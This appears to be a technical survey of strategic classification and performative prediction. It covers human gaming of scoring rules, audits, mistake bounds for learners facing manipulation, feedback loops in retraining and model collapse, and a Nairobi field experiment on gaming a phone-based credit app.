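If the shortcuts add 2.5 points an hour, no grading scheme can make studying the better choice. Half an hour on each shortcut would add 1.25 points to both scores, which beats an hour of studying under any scheme that rewards higher scores. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when no swap of this kind exists, the teacher can encourage the intended effort by grading on a weighted sum of the scores.

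They also cite Virginia Eubanks's concern about risk scores in child welfare. If using food stamps or public housing raises a family's score, the family may avoid help it needs. Nobody would call this gaming, but the scoring rule still encourages behaviour that its designers don't want.

In *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) consider a single score that people can raise more easily by gaming than by honest effort. In a one-off test, nobody would choose honest effort. The student above studies only because studying raises two scores at once. Repeated tests can change this, because people keep part of what they have learned but have to fake a score again each time.

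In this example, an honest point takes effort c⁺ and a faked point takes effort c⁻. A share γ of a skill survives until the next test, and people discount effort and rewards at the next test by a factor β. An honest point today saves the effort of earning γ points next time, which is worth βγc⁺ today. Its long-run net effort is therefore (1 − βγ)c⁺, or 28% of c⁺ if β = 0.9 and γ = 0.8.

If gaming costs less than that, no series of tests can encourage honest effort. If it costs more, Huang and colleagues show that a series with promotion and demotion can, under some further conditions on the rewards and cutoffs. But *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026), by the same three researchers, notes that under some rules completely unqualified people can reach very high levels by gaming.

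### Audits

An institution can also check what people claim. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) let it choose a classifier and an audit policy together. If the institution detects a fake with probability p, and a person who is caught loses Δ (the acceptance they hoped for plus any penalty), then faking carries an extra expected loss of pΔ.

In their example, a loan applicant falls one point short of the bar. She could earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, overstate her income for 0.3, or overstate her assets for 0.2. If the penalty Δ is 2 and the lender detects 5% of fakes, overstating her assets costs 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so she does that. At a detection rate of 40%, it would cost 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0, so she earns the credential instead. Whether she games the classifier or improves depends on the audit policy, since the classifier and her costs are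 the same in both cases.

A detection rate of 20% would deter her, since overstating her assets would then cost 0.6, as much as the credential. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that auditing more than is needed to deter gaming lowers welfare, because audits also lead to false accusations. Only the product pΔ matters to applicants who might fake, but honest applicants care how the institution achieves it. A firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little detection, while a planner who counts that harm prefers lighter penalties and more detection.

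Audits could also help the qualified applicants in the cutoff example. With Δ = 2 and a detection rate of 45%, faking even one point would have an expected cost of 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, so nobody would gain by gaming. The institution could keep its cutoff at 60 without any errors, and qualified applicants would be accepted at no cost to them. The institution would have to pay for the checks, however, and some honest applicants might be falsely accused.

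Auditing doesn't always lead people to improve. If acceptance isn't worth what it takes to improve honestly, deterring faking only makes people give up. If some people lose little when caught, the institution may do best to tolerate their faking, because deterring them would take too many checks. Deciding which claims to check can be NP-hard if inspections are limited and applicants can switch from one kind of fake to another.

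### When people don't know the rule or don't respond to it

Applicants in these models know the classifier, and in the audit model they also know the chance of detection. Real applicants often know neither, a problem that Ghalme and colleagues studied in 2021. Suppose the institution sets the cutoff at 69 but applicants believe it is still 60. Those at 51 to 59 spend 4.5 to reach 60 and gain nothing, while those at 60 to 68 stay where they are. The institution then rejects nine qualified people, as many errors as it made with the naive cutoff.

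Keeping the rule secret isn't a reliable defence against gaming either. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that people can learn about a rule from the decisions it leads to, and that secrecy favours insiders. Milli and colleagues give the example of self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

People who know the rule may still respond irrationally, which Ebrahimi and colleagues examined in user studies in 2025, or not respond at all. Suppose that at each score only a share s of applicants make a best response and the rest do nothing. At a cutoff k between 60 and 69, the expected number of errors is

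s(69 − k) + (1 − s)(k − 60).

The first term counts unqualified people who game successfully, and the second counts qualified people who don't move and get rejected. The best cutoff is 69 if s is above one half and 60 if it is below. With s = 0.3, a cutoff of 69 produces 6.3 errors and a cutoff of 60 produces 2.7. An institution that assumes everyone will game can therefore do worse than one that ignores gaming.

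Field experiments, covered in a later section, give some idea of how many people game in practice. Milli and colleagues suggest starting at the naive cutoff and raising it gradually, since people take time to learn how a classifier works. In this example, an institution that doesn't know how many people will respond could choose a cutoff of 64, which leads to between four and five errors whatever the value of s.

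## How many mistakes a learner makes when people respond to it

An institution that doesn't know the right rule can publish its best guess and correct it after each mistake. This is a form of online learning, in which examples arrive one at a time and the learner classifies each one, finds out the right answer and updates its rule. A mistake bound is a limit on the total number of mistakes a method can make on any sequence of examples.

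### Halving the list of candidates

Suppose a bank has N candidate rules, and one of them is always right, but the bank doesn't know which. The halving algorithm decides each case by a majority vote of the candidates still on the list. When the majority makes a mistake, the bank removes every candidate that was wrong, which is at least half of the list. After M mistakes, at most N/2^M candidates remain. The right rule is never removed, so N/2^M is at least 1, and M is at most log₂ N. With 1,000 candidates, the bank makes at most 9 mistakes, however many applicants it sees. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023) notes that for some lists no method can improve on this logarithmic growth.

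The proof requires the bank to know what decision each candidate rule would have produced for the applicant. If applicants adapt to the posted rule, the bank may not know this, because the same applicant might have shown different features under another rule.

### A star-shaped example

The previous section described people's possible changes by their costs. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2023), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, describe them with a manipulation graph, which Zhang and Conitzer introduced in 2021. Each node is a set of features, and an edge from x to x' means that a person with features x can change them to x'. Each round has three steps:

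1. The learner posts a rule.
2. A person arrives. If the rule rejects her features but accepts a neighbouring set, she moves there. Otherwise she stays.
3. The learner sees her features after any move, decides, and finds out whether she was qualified.

Moving along the graph doesn't change whether a person is qualified. The learner knows the graph, and one candidate rule makes no mistakes once people have responded to it.

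Their counterexample to halving is a star, with one central node joined to Δ outer ones. In hiring terms, suppose an application form has a box for listing one of ten fields. Specialists can list their own field or leave the box blank. Generalists can list any field or leave the box blank. The job needs one particular field, so generalists and specialists in that field are qualified, but the employer doesn't know which field it is. The employer has ten candidate rules, one for each field, and each rule hires only people who list its field.

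Only one of the ten candidate rules accepts any given field, so the majority vote rejects every application. A generalist gains nothing by listing a field, so she leaves the box blank and the employer wrongly rejects her. The employer would have hired her under any one of the ten rules, because she would have listed the field that rule required. The employer therefore can't eliminate any of the rules, and it will make the same mistake with every generalist who applies.

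The employer could instead take a majority vote of the ten candidate rules, based on whom each would hire after people respond. All ten would hire generalists, but only one would hire any given specialist, so the majority rule now accepts only blank forms. Specialists in the wrong fields leave the box blank and get hired. When one of them turns out to be unqualified, the employer can't tell which field she came from, so it again can't rule out any of the candidate rules.

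A better rule accepts every field not yet ruled out and rejects blank forms. The employer can then make a mistake only by hiring a specialist in a wrong field. Each mistake rules out that field, so the employer makes at most nine.

No deterministic method (one that makes no random choices) can guarantee fewer than nine mistakes. If the posted rule accepts blanks, an unqualified specialist can get hired. If it accepts a field but not blanks, an unqualified specialist in that field can get hired. If it accepts nothing, the employer rejects a qualified generalist. In each case, at most one candidate rule would have made the same mistake, so after nine mistakes at least one of the ten would have made none. Without any gaming, halving would have made at most three mistakes.

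### Bounds that depend on the number of possible moves

Write Δ for the graph's largest degree, the most moves open to any one person. Ahmadi and colleagues repair halving by lowering the threshold for acceptance. Their biased majority vote accepts a set of features if at least a share 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining candidates accept it. After a mistake, it removes candidates as follows:

- If the learner accepted an unqualified person, it removes every candidate that accepts the features she showed. The perfect rule rejects everything she could reach, so it stays.
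- If the learner rejected a qualified person, she can't have moved, so her true features are visible. The learner removes every candidate that rejects both those features and all their neighbours.

Either way, at least a share 1/(Δ + 2) of the candidates go. In the second case this is because she could show at most Δ + 1 sets of features, counting her own, and each had the support of less than 1/(Δ + 2) of the candidates. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

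(Δ + 2) ln N.

With 1,000 candidates and three possible moves per person (Δ = 3), the method makes at most 34 mistakes, compared with at most 9 for halving when nobody moves. If Δ = 0, the threshold is one half and the method is ordinary halving. Some dependence on Δ is unavoidable, because every deterministic method can make Δ − 1 mistakes on the star.

The learner can make more mistakes when no candidate is perfect. If the best candidate makes OPT mistakes, a weighted version of the vote makes at most e(Δ + 2)(ln N + OPT), where e is about 2.7. On the star, an adversary can make any deterministic employer err on every applicant while the best of the ten candidates errs on at most a tenth of them.

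*Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) shows that many of the extra mistakes come from having to post the rule before seeing the person. An employer that knew each applicant's true field in advance could post a separate rule for each. It would accept generalists and reject specialists until it wrongly rejected a specialist, and that single mistake would reveal the right field. If the employer learned the true field only after the decision, the worst case would still be nine mistakes.

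### The strategic Littlestone dimension

The bound (Δ + 2) ln N gives no finite limit when the list of candidates is infinite, such as every possible cutoff on a continuous score. In ordinary online learning, the Littlestone dimension replaces log₂ N. It is the depth of the deepest tree in which each node is an example, the two branches are its possible labels, and every path from top to bottom agrees with some rule in the class. An adversary can follow this tree and contradict the learner's prediction at each level. Nick Littlestone proved in 1988 that this depth equals the best possible mistake bound.

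Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Strategic Littlestone Dimension*, extend the tree to people who move. A node x now has one branch for a wrong rejection seen at x, and a branch for a wrong acceptance seen at x or at each of its neighbours. For every path, some rule h in the class must be consistent with all the mistakes on it, in this sense:

- After a wrong rejection at v, h must accept a person who starts at v, once she has responded to h.
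- After a wrong acceptance at v, h must reject at least one person who could have shown features v.

The second condition is weaker because the learner doesn't know where the person started. The strategic Littlestone dimension, SLdim(H, G), is the greatest depth of such a tree for the class of rules H and the graph G. Their theorem is that, if some rule in H makes no mistakes,

lowest worst-case number of mistakes of any deterministic method = SLdim(H, G).

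The method that achieves this accepts a set of features exactly when wrongly accepting it would lower the dimension of the remaining rules. Every mistake, whether a wrong acceptance or a wrong rejection, then lowers the dimension by at least one.

For the ten hiring rules, the ordinary Littlestone dimension is 1, because if people can't move, an employer could reject everyone until it found a qualified specialist. The strategic dimension is 9. In general, Cohen and colleagues prove that a class with Littlestone dimension d has a mistake bound of dΔ, up to a logarithmic factor, so the bound is finite whenever d and Δ are both finite.

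Learners don't always make more mistakes when people have more possible moves. If everyone can take on any features, each rule accepts either everybody or nobody, and the strategic dimension is 1 even when Δ is infinite. But a perfect rule then exists only if everybody is qualified or nobody is, so we can infer little from the low dimension about how well an institution could select people.

### What randomization gains

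On the star, an employer can make far fewer mistakes by picking one of the remaining fields at random and posting the rule that accepts only that field. A specialist in a wrong field gains nothing by leaving the box blank, so she lists her field and the employer can rule it out. It hires her by mistake only if the field it posted is hers. The expected number of mistakes is at most 1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2, or about 1.9, compared with nine without randomization.

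The employer has to draw the rule at random and show it to applicants before they respond. The 2023 paper by Ahmadi and colleagues shows that if applicants know only each form's chance of success, an adversary can force an average of one mistake for every two applicants on the star when moves are free. If the employer keeps the draw secret, specialists still have a reason to hide their field, which the employer needs to see.

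Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, asked whether randomization always helps. Their method sometimes accepts everybody. Nobody then has a reason to move, so the learner sees true features and can check every candidate against them. Otherwise, it posts a random candidate from those still on the list. That candidate is unlikely to make a mistake about a person unless many candidates are wrong about them, in which case a round of accepting everybody removes many candidates.

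With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 applicants, the method accepts everybody about 2.6% of the time and makes at most about 519 mistakes in expectation. The biased vote's bound is 34 mistakes if each person has three possible moves and 704 if each has 100, so randomization is most useful when people have many ways to respond. However, a bank might be unwilling to lend to 263 applicants without screening them.

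For a class with Littlestone dimension d and T people, Hutton and colleagues prove that some randomized method keeps expected mistakes within a constant factor of

min{√(Td log Δ), dΔ log Δ},

and that in some cases every method makes at least a constant times

min{√(Td), dΔ}.

Once T exceeds dΔ², the lower bound is dΔ, so in the worst case randomization saves at most a logarithmic factor.

The hard case has a hidden number i* between 1 and n. Rule i accepts only the features p_i, and an unqualified person in group i can change their features to any p_j except p_i. The adversary keeps sending unqualified people from group i*. Every rule except rule i* accepts them, so each mistake rules out only the number the learner just tried. Accepting everybody would reveal the group at once, but if the learner does so too often, the adversary instead sends unqualified people whose features reveal nothing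 about i*.

The gain is clearer when no candidate is perfect. Regret is the learner's mistakes minus those the best candidate would have made if people had responded to it instead. Hutton and colleagues achieve an expected regret of order √(T log N), which matches ordinary online learning and avoids the factor Δ that multiplies OPT for deterministic methods. The learner can achieve this rate only by posting rules outside its list of candidates, such as accepting everybody.

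### How a simple class can become unlearnable

An institution that can train before it makes real decisions cares only about the errors of its final rule. A class of rules is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if, for any chosen tolerance, a finite random sample is enough to find, with high probability, a rule whose error is within that tolerance of the best in the class. This is possible exactly when the class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way.

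Cohen and colleagues prove that if the VC dimension is d when nobody changes their features, it is at most about d log(Δd) when people respond to the classifier. The dependence on Δ is much weaker than in online learning because the learner can accept everybody during training, see their true features, and then work out how they would respond to each rule.

This result requires Δ to be finite. If people can move any distance up to r along a line, each has infinitely many possible moves. In *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) construct a class on the line whose VC dimension is 1 when nobody moves but infinite for every r above zero.

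A small version of the construction has one rule for each subset of the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The rule for {1, 3} accepts only the points 1.101 and 3.101, and the rule for {3} accepts only 3.001. The digits after the decimal point encode the subset, so no two rules accept the same point. A single accepted point therefore identifies the rule, and the VC dimension is 1.

If three people are at 1⅓, 2⅓ and 3⅓ and each can move by up to ⅓, then under the rule for {1, 3}, the people at 1⅓ and 3⅓ can reach an accepted point and the one at 2⅓ can't. The eight rules produce all eight combinations of decisions for these people, so knowing whether two of them are qualified doesn't help predict whether the third is. The same construction with n numbers gives a VC dimension of n.

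Filmus and colleagues show that this can't happen if a formula with a fixed number of adjustable parameters describes the rules, and another formula describes which moves are possible. The formulas can use arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms. This covers linear scores, decision trees, neural networks with common activation functions and most standard measures of distance. People may also differ in how far they can move. With k parameters, the number of examples needed for an error of at most ε is, for small ε, roughly proportional to

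k log(1/ε)/ε.

The possible moves affect only a constant in a smaller term of the bound. The general theorem gives no value for that constant, so a bank can't use the theorem to work out how many records to collect. Explicit bounds exist for narrower classes, such as rules and moves described by polynomial inequalities. The theorem excludes moves with an endlessly oscillating pattern.

### When the learner doesn't know every possible move

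A learner that knows nothing about the graph can still try its candidate rules one at a time and discard each after its first mistake. The perfect rule is never discarded, so a learner with N candidates makes at most N − 1 mistakes. With 1,000 candidates, the limit is 999 mistakes, compared with 9 for the halving method when people don't move.

The learner can do better if it can list all the moves people might make. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang show that a slightly modified biased vote still works if the list includes moves nobody can make, although each extra move may raise Δ and therefore the bound. Leaving out a real move is more dangerous. Suppose a qualified person could satisfy the perfect rule only by making a move that isn't on the list. If the learner wrongly rejects her, it will calculate that the perfect rule would have rejected her too, and discard that rule.

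Cohen and colleagues also consider a learner that knows only that the true graph belongs to a given family. In training, it sees a person's features and posts a rule that accepts everything except those features. The person then moves to a random neighbour, which reveals one possible move. The learner picks the graph with the fewest moves among those that fit all the moves seen and under which some candidate makes no mistakes. It prefers fewer moves because a graph that allowed every move would fit any data.

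A learner can therefore still correct itself from counterexamples when people respond, if their possible responses are limited and the learner knows them, but it may make many more mistakes than halving would. The online bounds assume that the learner discovers all its mistakes, whereas a bank rarely finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid. They also assume that a person's qualification stays fixed while her features change. A later section on correcting AI systems drops this second assumption.

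## Responses that build up over time or come from several models

The distribution map D(θ) gives the same data for a model whatever the bank deployed before it, so it can't represent debts that borrowers still carry from an earlier model. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replaced it with a transition map, Tr, that also takes the previous distribution as an input:

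d_t = Tr(d_{t−1}; θ_t).

This version is called "stateful" because the population carries its state from one round into the next. The counterpart of a stable model is a stable pair, made up of a model and a distribution. The model is the best fit to the distribution, and deploying it again leaves the distribution unchanged.

Let ε now limit both influences, so that a one-unit change in either the previous distribution or the parameters moves the next distribution by at most ε. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining after every round converges to a single stable pair if

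ε(1 + β/γ) < 1.

Here β and γ are the smoothness and strong convexity constants from the 2020 theorem, which required only ε < γ/β. The new condition is stricter because the effects of a change in the model accumulate over time. A one-unit change moves the data by up to ε in the next round, by up to a further ε² in the round after that, and so on, for a total of up to ε/(1 − ε). The new condition requires this total, rather than ε alone, to be less than γ/β.

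In one example, the average outcome is 1 + ε × (previous average + forecast). At ε = 0.6, each round of retraining changes the forecast by 1.2 times as much as the round before, so the forecasts grow without limit. If the outcome didn't depend on the previous average, the forecasts would settle at 2.5.

Brown and colleagues admit that an institution has no clear way to verify that a fixed transition map exists, let alone measure its sensitivity.

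### Closing half of the remaining distance

A simple kind of memory is slow adjustment. Suppose people close half of the remaining distance in each round:

d_t = ½d_{t−1} + ½D(θ_t).

In the video platform example with b = 0.5, each minute of forecast watch time eventually adds half a minute of viewing. The platform has long forecast zero, and visitors watch for 1 minute. It then retrains and deploys a forecast of 1. Average viewing will eventually reach 1.5 minutes, but it is only 1.25 after one round, 1.375 after two and 1.44 after three.

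A developer who retrains after one round sees half of the response, so each minute forecast seems to add 0.25 minutes of viewing instead of 0.5. A stable forecast calculated from that figure would be 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33 minutes, but the true one is 2 minutes. If the developer leaves the model unchanged, watch time keeps rising, which is easy to mistake for a change in taste unrelated to the platform.

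Measuring the response too early does more harm when the developer is searching for the optimal model. Suppose the bus company from earlier sections raises its service from four buses an hour to six. Riders per bus will eventually rise from 3 to 4.5, but after one round they have reached only 3.75. Using the figures 3 and 3.75, the company calculates that profit peaks at six buses, so it stays there and eventually earns 9, whereas ten buses would have earned it 25.

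If stability is the only goal, retraining early does less harm. When the platform retrains after every round, its forecast reaches 1.82 after six rounds. Retraining every three rounds brings the forecast only to 1.68, but takes two retrainings instead of six. Brown and colleagues found that this trade-off holds in general, and that waiting takes longer overall.

Slow adjustment can even help retraining converge. On the rainy road with b = −1.2, forecasts diverged because drivers overreacted at once. If drivers instead close half the distance per round, retraining multiplies the error by −0.1 each round and the forecasts settle quickly. At b = 1.2 the multiplier is 1.1, so the error still grows, but more slowly. None of these cases meets the convergence condition, since closing half the distance already makes ε at least 0.5, so not meeting it is no evidence that retraining will fail.

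### Groups that respond at different speeds

Some people hear about a new model sooner than others. Brown and colleagues simulated this using three copies of the population from the earlier credit example. One group responded to the current model, another to the previous one, and the slowest to the one before that.

In the first ten rounds, at a moderate strength of response, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest when the lender retrained every round. Brown and colleagues had conjectured that waiting for everyone to catch up before retraining would treat the groups more equally, but the gap with waiting was 2.09%, which they did not consider a clear advantage. The groups were identical at the start, so the whole gap came from how fast they responded. The researchers wrote the response rule themselves, as in the original simulation.

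### When a policy changes its own rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy π, a rule that picks an action in each state of its environment. Each action brings a reward and leads to a new state. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) let both the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states depend on the deployed policy. For example, a self-driving car may change how pedestrians and other drivers behave.

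Write V(π, π') for the expected total reward of policy π' in the environment that π produced, with later rewards counting for less. The two definitions then mirror the earlier ones:

- π is performatively stable if V(π, π) ≥ V(π, π') for every π'.
- π is performatively optimal if V(π, π) ≥ V(π', π') for every π'.

Their smallest example has one state and two actions. Suppose a music service plays new artists a fraction θ of the time and familiar songs otherwise. A new artist earns a reward of 0.5 − 0.2θ and a familiar song earns 0.5 + 0.2θ. Playing only familiar songs is stable, because at θ = 0 both choices earn 0.5. Playing new artists a quarter of the time is optimal and earns 0.525 on average. But familiar songs then earn 0.55 and new artists 0.45, so a service that retrains will drop the new artists and return to earning 0.5.

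Retraining is harder to control here than in prediction. A change in the chances of moving between states makes some patterns of behaviour possible and others impossible, so each round has a different set of options. A tiny change in rewards can also make the best policy jump from one action to another, as happened with the trader who swung between two extreme positions.

Mandal and colleagues prevent such jumps with regularization, a penalty added to the objective. Let d(s, a) be how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The learner maximizes

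total reward − (λ/2) × sum of d(s, a)².

The penalty favours spreading visits over many states and actions, and a larger λ makes the best policy change more gradually. Retraining converges to a stable policy for this objective if

λ > 12S^(3/2)(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − g)⁴,

where S is the number of states, ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the rewards and the transitions, and g is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later.

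This guarantee requires a very heavy penalty. With ten states, four actions, g = 0.9 and both sensitivities at only 0.001, λ must exceed about 197,000. The penalty term is then at least 247,000, while the total reward can't exceed 10 if each reward is at most 1, so the rewards would have almost no effect on the policy. However, Mandal and colleagues prove that as the sensitivities approach zero, the regularized policy approaches a stable policy, and also an optimal one, for the original rewards.

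The simulation needed a much smaller penalty. One agent steered a token across a grid, and other agents could override its moves in exchange for a lower reward. With g = 0.9, a penalty of λ = 1 was enough for retraining to settle unless the other agents' response was very abrupt. When the penalty was too small, retraining never settled.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal, 2024) extended the convergence result to environments with infinitely many states, provided a limited number of features can describe them. All this work aims for a stable policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes earlier methods because such a policy may be suboptimal, and seeks an algorithm that reaches the optimal one.

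Users of a platform also adapt gradually. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, combined the two extensions and compared three schedules:

- Retrain after every round.
- Keep the policy for k rounds, then retrain on data from the last round only.
- Keep the policy for k rounds, then retrain on data from all of them, with more from the recent ones.

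Waiting is most useful when the environment depends strongly on its own past and only weakly on the current policy. The schedules that wait then need a smaller penalty to guarantee convergence. Combining data from several rounds also reduces how much data each round must supply, because older data is nearly as informative as new data when the environment changes slowly.

In a similar grid simulation with k = 3, the mixed schedule settled fastest, whether the other agent adapted quickly or slowly. It drew about 30%, 33% and 37% of its data from the three rounds. Rank and colleagues attribute its advantage to the larger amount of data used in each retraining. They tracked each policy's distance from the final policy of its own run, which measures how fast a method settles but not how good its final policy is.

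### Several models, one population

If one bank tightens its lending rules, the applicants it rejects apply to other banks, which changes those banks' data too. Zhang and colleagues use this example to explain multiplayer performative prediction, which Narang and colleagues introduced in 2022. Each deployer has its own model and loss, but its data depend on all the deployers' models.

The deployers are at a stable equilibrium if each model is the best fit to the data that all the models together produce. At a Nash equilibrium, no deployer can lower its own performative risk by switching models while the others keep theirs. The two equilibria differ in the same way as stable and optimal models, since only the Nash condition accounts for how a deployer's switch would change its own data.

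Farina and Perdomo give the condition under which Narang and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable equilibrium:

√(sum over i of (ε_iβ_i/γ_i)²) < 1.

Each deployer's ratio from the 2020 theorem enters the sum, so the condition becomes harder to meet as deployers join.

Suppose n navigation services forecast the delay on one road. If they all forecast ten minutes, the delay is ten minutes. Each extra minute that one service forecasts sends drivers elsewhere and cuts the delay by half a minute. The left side of the condition is then n/2. When the services retrain, one on its own converges, but two cycle and three diverge.

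Smaller steps help, as they did with one service, but the step size matters. Piliouras and Yu showed in 2022 that simple learning rules can become chaotic when several forecasters predict the same outcome. The navigation services can illustrate this if each one adjusts its forecast in proportion instead of retraining fully:

new forecast = old forecast × exp(η × (delay − old forecast)),

with times in units of ten minutes and a learning rate η. This is what happens when all the services start from the same forecast:

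| Services | Full retraining | Proportional steps, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | converges | converges |
| 2 | cycles | converges slowly |
| 3 | diverges | alternates between about 3 and 17 minutes |
| 4 | diverges | chaotic |

Chaos means the forecasts follow an exact rule but never settle into a repeating pattern, and small initial differences grow. If the four services start at 5 minutes, they forecast 8 minutes after ten rounds, but if they start at 5.1, they forecast 14. An analyst with these records would probably attribute the variation to the weather. With η = 0.5, all four services converge to ten minutes.

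Farina and Perdomo's result holds for any number of deployers. If each one uses a no-regret algorithm, the mixture of all the rounds so far is nearly stable, however strongly the models interact. This means that no deployer could have done much better on average with a single fixed model, given the data that appeared. But the individual forecasts may keep changing. To deploy the mixture, the deployers would all have to use their models from the same randomly drawn past round, because the guarantee covers their joint record and not independent draws from it.

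### Text written by earlier models

Language models learn from public text, which increasingly includes the output of earlier language models. The pool of text is the state, in this section's terms, and each model changes it for the next. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, describe how errors and biases could compound over successive generations of models. Even when developers pay people to label data, the labels may come from a model, because some annotators use one to do the work.

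The best-known result about this loop is model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024. When each model trains on text from the one before, rare content disappears. For example, suppose a model trains on 100 texts and writes 100 new ones to replace them, reproducing each feature, on average, as often as it occurred in the originals. A feature found in only one original text has a 37% chance of being absent from the new texts, and once it is gone, no later model can learn it.

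One measure of variety is the chance that two randomly drawn texts differ in some feature. It shrinks by 1% per generation on average, even if nobody prefers common content, because each pool is a random sample from the previous one. After 100 generations 37% of the original variety remains, and after 500 less than 1%.

It is a strong assumption that new texts replace the old ones. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that the result changes if the original data are kept and generated data are added to them. In the same calculation, the tenth generation's texts make up only one-eleventh of the accumulated pool, so their sampling errors have little effect, and later errors have even less. On average, the pool keeps about 99.4% of its variety no matter how many generations follow.

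Kolt and colleagues are similarly cautious, writing that large amounts of synthetic data can degrade models "in some circumstances". They also note that synthetic data were central to developing reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1.

People also choose which outputs to publish, and keeping the original data gives much weaker protection against the effects of this choice. Suppose the pools are large enough that chance plays no part, half of the original texts are in a style that people like, and people publish outputs in this style twice as often as other outputs.

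| What each model trains on | Liked style after 1 generation | After 10 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest published outputs only | 67% | 99.9% | 100% |
| All text so far | 58% | 78% | 100% |
| Half original text, half latest outputs | 58% | 64% | 64% |

Sampling errors go in both directions and largely cancel out as text accumulates. Selection favors the same style every time, so accumulation only slows that style's spread. The spread stops only if original text keeps a fixed share of the pool, like the share of data that no model influences in Lee and Zrnic's mixture.

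A check for stability would not detect the loss of variety. Farina and Perdomo's no-regret guarantee also holds when the data depend on past deployments. So retraining on all text so far counts as stable for squared error, even in the second row of the table, where all the other styles shrink towards zero.

To hold the original share fixed, a developer has to know which texts people wrote without a model. Text collected before language models were common is safe to use but becomes outdated. For newer text, Kolt and colleagues report that it remains difficult to detect generated content and exclude it from training data.

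## Measured effects of deployed systems on behaviour and opinion

Most experiments in this field, like the credit simulation, use responses that the researchers invented. A few studies have measured how real people respond, but most are short, and they usually stop before anyone retrains the model on the data it changed.

### Separating a model's effect from other change

A bank can separate the defaults that a new model causes from those with outside causes by using the new model for a random half of its applicants and the old model for the rest. Suppose the default rate rises from 5% to 8% under the new model and from 5% to 7% under the old one. A recession would affect both groups alike, so outside causes explain two of the three percentage points and the new model explains the third.

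Comparing randomized groups works only if the treatment of one group doesn't affect the other. If a navigation service sends a new forecast to a random half of its drivers, it may find no difference between the halves even if the forecast has shortened everyone's delay, because all the drivers are in the same traffic. To measure that effect, the service would have to randomize whole cities or days instead of drivers.

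Gaming causes a similar difficulty, since people who learn a rule can pass it on. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight argue in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) that, for the most consequential decisions, revealing the rule to a test group may irreversibly reveal it to the whole market. They ran their own experiment on a rule that no one would use afterwards.

### A phone app that people tried to fool

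In Kenya, lenders offer small loans through apps that score applicants by how they use their phones. In 2018, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Björkegren and colleagues built a similar app and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in public places around Nairobi. Participants could keep the app on their phones for about 16 weeks. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so the app paid participants according to what it inferred about them.

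Each week the app gave every participant a randomly chosen challenge. Simple challenges paid for one kind of behaviour, such as 3 shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent. Participants sent about 24.5 more texts a week for each cent offered per text, or about 70 more at the 3-cent rate. Other behaviours responded less to payment. Offering an extra cent for each person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only half a person, and the effect on missed incoming calls could have been due to chance.

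People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. The researchers estimated that gaming was 2.5 times easier for someone at the 90th percentile than for someone at the 10th.

In the complex challenges, participants earned up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that they had a high income. The standard rule, fitted to data from weeks without incentives, rewarded outgoing calls and penalized outgoing texts. Some participants saw the rule and others saw only the goal.

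| Change in weekly behaviour | Rule hidden | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | −6.6 (standard error 9.9) | +11.8 (9.1) |
| Outgoing texts | +14.4 (16.4) | −15.7 (15.0) |

Participants who saw the rule moved in the direction it rewarded, and those who didn't see it moved the other way. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) cites these results as an example of how far real responses can be from the theory's exact best responses. But none of the four changes is statistically significant, so people who had to guess the rule may not have responded consistently.

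The researchers then tested a rule designed to withstand gaming. They had used the simple challenges to estimate a cost matrix C, which describes how hard each behaviour is to change. If a rule pays b for each action, people shift their behaviour from x to x + C⁻¹b. The robust rule has the lowest expected value of

(y − b₀ − b·(x + C⁻¹b))²,

where y is the correct payment and b₀ is a constant. Björkegren and colleagues call this rule "stable". In the terms used here it is the performatively optimal rule for the assumed response, because b determines both the prediction and the shift in behaviour. It is a rare field test of the plug-in approach that Miller and colleagues tried only in simulation.

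The robust rule put less weight on texts, which are cheap to fake. Across challenges about income, intelligence and phone activity, the typical prediction errors (root mean squared, in dollars per week) were:

| Rule | Hidden | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.00 | 4.93 |
| Robust | 3.80 | 4.31 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The researchers estimated that transparency with the robust rule worsened performance by no more than 8%, but that figure compares the disclosed robust rule with the hidden standard one. The disclosed robust rule performed 13% worse than its own hidden version.

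Each figure in the table comes from 216 to 252 person-weeks, so the differences are uncertain. For income alone, the standard rule's error was 3.55 in weeks without a challenge and 3.24 when people tried to look rich without knowing the rule. That difference is as large as the loss of accuracy from disclosing the rule, which the experiment was designed to measure. The income rules also had little accuracy to lose, because a model with three phone behaviours explained less than 2% of the variation in income.

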